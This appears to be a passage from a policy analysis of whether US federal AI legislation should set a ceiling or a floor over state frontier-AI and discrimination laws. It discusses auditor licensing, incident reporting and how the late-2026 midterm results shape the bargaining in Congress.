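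The three state laws on frontier AI are so similar that there is little inconsistency to fix. State laws on discrimination differ far more, as Colorado and Texas show, so the case for uniformity is strongest on the subject where Congress has proposed no standard. One reason to start with frontier hazards anyway is that a pathogen or a cyberattack easily crosses state lines, whereas a landlord's rejection of a tenant happens within one state.

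Bullock argues more convincingly for federal rules on the ground that states lack the capacity to enforce their own. Illinois requires yearly audits, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the statute gives officials no explicit power to write detailed standards. Auditors would probably compete to be the least demanding. The Commerce Department could license auditors and revoke their licences. California's SB 53 sets no minimum quality for the frameworks it requires, so xAI can comply with one that Bullock calls "barebones". Federal regulators could set a minimum. Both remedies depend on federal officials wanting to carry them out, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

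Opponents reply that states have acted while Congress has had years to do so and has not. By Just Security's count, 38 states have adopted nearly 100 AI measures. Carson said the June draft would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into "a federal ceiling". Carson also said that state legislators had protected families from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled.

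The laws that states have not written yet may matter more than the existing ones. Bullock says lawmakers meant the current frontier statutes as a beginning, and expects states to pass stronger ones as the dangers become harder to deny. A federal ceiling set in 2026 would block those stronger laws, and Congress might not revise it for a long time. Even recent laws have fallen behind the technology. New York's reporting duty, as legislators settled it in March, would probably not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

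That last example also counts against the states, because the House bill would have required the report. But it supports a strong federal duty, which doesn't require a ceiling on state law. Congress could license auditors and collect incident reports while letting California require more. Companies would face some extra work in the stricter states, but so far those states have largely copied one another.

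### After the midterms

Democrats won the November elections and are set to control both chambers of Congress in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

House plans have already moved toward making the federal rules a floor. The November plans would keep stronger state laws in place. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. A floor would remove the main objection that Carson and Steinhauser raised in June. It would also remove much of what drew Obernolte and the industry to the bargain, because companies would still have to track every state's laws.

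Republicans keep considerable power to insist on a ceiling, because Trump can veto a bill and most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. If H.R. 9925 has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Early in the year, Leicht predicted that the best time to pass AI legislation would be between the midterms and the next primaries, when fewer politicians are campaigning. If that is right, the serious bargaining will happen in the first half of 2027, with Democrats setting the agenda.

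By then the New York, Illinois and Colorado laws will also have taken effect, all on 1 January. A federal ceiling would then cancel rules that companies had already paid to follow, whereas in 2026 it would have replaced mostly future obligations.
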